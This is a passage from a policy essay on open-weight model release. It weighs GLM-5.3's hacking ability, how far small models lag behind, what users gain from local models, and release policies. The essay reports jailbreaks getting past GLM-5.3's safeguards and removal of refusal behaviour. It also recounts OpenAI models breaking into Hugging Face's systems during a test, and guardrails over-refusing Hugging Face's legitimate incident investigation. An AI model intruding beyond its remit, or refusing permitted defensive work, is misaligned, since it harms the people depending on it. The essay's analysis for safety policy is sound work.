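Attackers might not have to remove refusal. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never past those of Anthropic's own models. Fasano and colleagues conclude that releasing GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, while also helping defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, so outside confirmation matters. Fasano and colleagues cite the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight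 model.

There is less evidence of actual harm. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that by 6 October, more than a month after the model's weights became public, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, made this observation and thought it weakened the case for banning them. But a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. Axios reported in August that security researchers had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

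By the end of October, Lambert (2026) was reconsidering the cyber risks of open models in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. People had begun to speak of a "Black October" after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which Lambert describes as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. The number of disclosures is hard to interpret because it also rises when defenders find and report flaws. Lambert thinks the strain on security teams may be a sign that the system is working.

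Other observers disagree about how alarmed to be. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* quotes Greg Brockman, president of GLM-5.3's rival OpenAI, warning that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The same article cites a joint US and UK evaluation of Kimi K3 to suggest that the alarm may exceed the threat. Even if the alarm is justified, it concerns models that need a rack of expensive hardware.

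GLM-5.3 lowers the marginal risk of releasing a small model that runs on a laptop and is worse at hacking, because a capable attacker can rent servers and run GLM-5.3 instead. The small model could still help people who can't afford the servers or don't want a hosting company to see what they're doing. A stronger argument for restraint is that this ability appeared in public weights only about four months after Anthropic announced it.

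### How long until it runs at home

Whether small models will soon have such abilities depends on how quickly they match the best large ones. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI estimates a lag of 6 to 12 months for the best model that fits on one top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. It adds that the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

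The scores that Epoch AI collected for gpt-oss-20b, the laptop version of OpenAI's model, show how much the answer depends on the test.

| Test | Score of gpt-oss-20b, August 2025 | First closed model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, a mix of tests | 49 | o1, December 2024 | 8 months |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 62 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 11 months |
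| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | 74 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 15 months |
| LMArena, users' ratings of replies | 1,330 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 15 months |

The lag in users' ratings is among the longest, and those ratings are the hardest of these scores to raise by training on similar questions. The lag for phone-sized models also varies by test. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B was 11 months behind on GPQA Diamond and 17 months behind on MMLU-Pro. Tunguz, an investor, says that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, running on a phone, matched GPT-4o 23 months after GPT-4o came out. That comparison seems to rest on a single test of short programming problems, so it doesn't show that the two models are equally good overall.

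None of these tests measures hacking, and the estimates for hacking cover open-weight models of any size, not just small ones. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in June 2026. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is consistent with this, rating the model's cyber ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

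Fitting the same ability on one graphics card takes longer. AI Engineer, which runs a conference for developers, summarises a 2026 talk in which Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on an RTX 5090 by late 2027, an estimate he called conservative. Since GLM-5.2 was about level with a closed model from February 2026, the prediction implies a total lag of roughly 20 months or more between the closed model and one of similar ability that runs on a single card, well above Epoch AI's figure.

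If small models lag by 6 to 12 months, one that builds exploits as well as Mythos Preview could run on a gaming card between October 2026 and April 2027. If the lag is closer to 20 months, that would happen at the end of 2027 or later. The later date seems more likely, because building an exploit takes hours of sustained work, and small models are probably further behind on that than on short questions. It would take longer still for such a model to run on phones. Makers and governments have roughly one or two years to prepare, but the estimates aren't precise enough to plan around a particular month.

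By the same arithmetic, the date for biology may already have passed. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as having High biological capability in July 2025. With a lag of 6 to 12 months, a model that runs on a gaming card would reach similar test scores between January and July 2026. But Hong and colleagues ran their trial with models from the same period and found that the models helped only modestly. A small model that crosses OpenAI's threshold in tests may therefore still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory, so crossing the threshold is better treated as a reason to test further than as proof of danger.

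### What people gain from a release

Many of the benefits of small models come from running them on one's own machine. Vonk values a model that nobody can take away, reprice or quietly change. Some developers using Apple's model saw working apps fail after an apparent change to its guardrails. Local models also keep private information on the device, so a health app can summarise someone's glucose readings without sending them to a company. They also work without a connection.

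Businesses have similar reasons. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* says that security teams often work with logs and vulnerability reports that they can't easily send outside their own systems. It adds that a company running the model itself takes over the monitoring and safety testing that a provider would otherwise do. Researchers need weights to study a model's internals, which a paid interface doesn't normally expose. Arditi and colleagues could not have found the refusal direction without that access.

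Supporters also make a political argument. Elizabeth Seger, of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, says the clearest case for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours more caution. Both companies have a commercial interest in the debate, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Lawfare cites a source close to the Trump administration who says that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

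Defenders also benefit from open models. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, an open model, because the guardrails on leading American models had blocked its requests for help, a case of over-refusal with serious consequences.

How these benefits compare with the risk depends on the model's size. Large open-weight models can't run offline on a phone, so releasing a small one gives people benefits they can't get otherwise. The release currently adds little serious risk, because people can already do more harm with larger open models. For most small models, it is therefore hard to argue that the risk outweighs the benefit.

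The best reply is that these benefits rarely depend on the dangerous abilities. A phone assistant can summarise messages without knowing much virology. If a developer can remove the dangerous knowledge and keep nearly everything else, the model's benefits don't justify leaving that knowledge in. This argument is stronger for biology than for hacking, where the dangerous skill is close to ordinary programming.

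### Release policies

OpenAI argues in its model card that a maker of open weights should test how a malicious person could feasibly modify them, including by fine-tuning. Few makers of small models could repeat OpenAI's full procedure, which used some of the best training methods in the industry, but they may not need to. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the gain in biology came from removing refusal and giving the model a web browser, so a much cheaper test would have revealed most of that gain. The maker does have to keep the modified model secure, as OpenAI did by not releasing its own.

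A test is useful only if a bad result can change the decision, so the maker should decide beforehand what score would stop the release. It should also compare the model with a fixed standard, not just with its latest rivals. Otherwise, each release may seem acceptable because it adds only a little risk, even as the total risk grows.

A developer whose model does badly on such a test can filter the relevant material out of the training data and train again. Partial filtering may not be enough. OpenAI cut several biology data sets by about half when it trained gpt-oss, and the model still did as well on biology as its general ability would predict. O'Brien and colleagues filtered much more strictly and got far better results. Strict filtering should suit a phone model better than a research assistant, because fewer of its users will miss the legitimate science that is also removed.

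Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, quoted by Baptista and Chen, believes this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. The delay was a step forward, but two weeks is very short. CAISI and Anthropic both published their assessments in the second half of September, when the weights were already public.

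Staged release works best when defenders can use the time to fix something. They can patch a browser, but people won't get much better at spotting fraud in two weeks or even six months. Small models lag behind larger ones, which already gives defenders some warning. If GLM-5.3's abilities reach a laptop in late 2027, defenders will have had more than a year to fix the flaws that such a model can find. CFG's *Beyond the binary* proposes a broader version of staged release, called selective openness, which treats fully open and fully closed release as two ends of a range.

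Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that restrictions would make people less safe because defenders have more to gain from AI than attackers do. In Saxe's view, defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before releasing it, while skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation. Saxe adds that AI capable of writing deceptive messages has been available for years without transforming attackers' operations, and wants American companies to release more open-weight models.

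This argument is strong for hacking as long as defenders adopt the tools quickly, but small organisations with old software often don't. The argument also doesn't carry over to biology, where defenders can't fix a vulnerability by installing an update.

In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports their warning that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the call to prepare as an admission that governments can no longer limit hacking abilities to well-meaning people. The Trump administration nevertheless appeared in August to be considering ways to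 regulate open models.

For makers of small models, the most useful of these policies is testing without refusal, because it shows whether any of the others are needed. A 3-billion-parameter phone assistant that knows little virology and can't build an exploit can be released without delay, and its maker can publish the scores to show why. If a 30-billion-parameter agent does well on either the virology or the exploit test, its maker should filter out what it can and give defenders early access where they can use it, even if a larger open model does better. The maker should withhold the weights if the remaining ability would give novices serious help towards mass harm.
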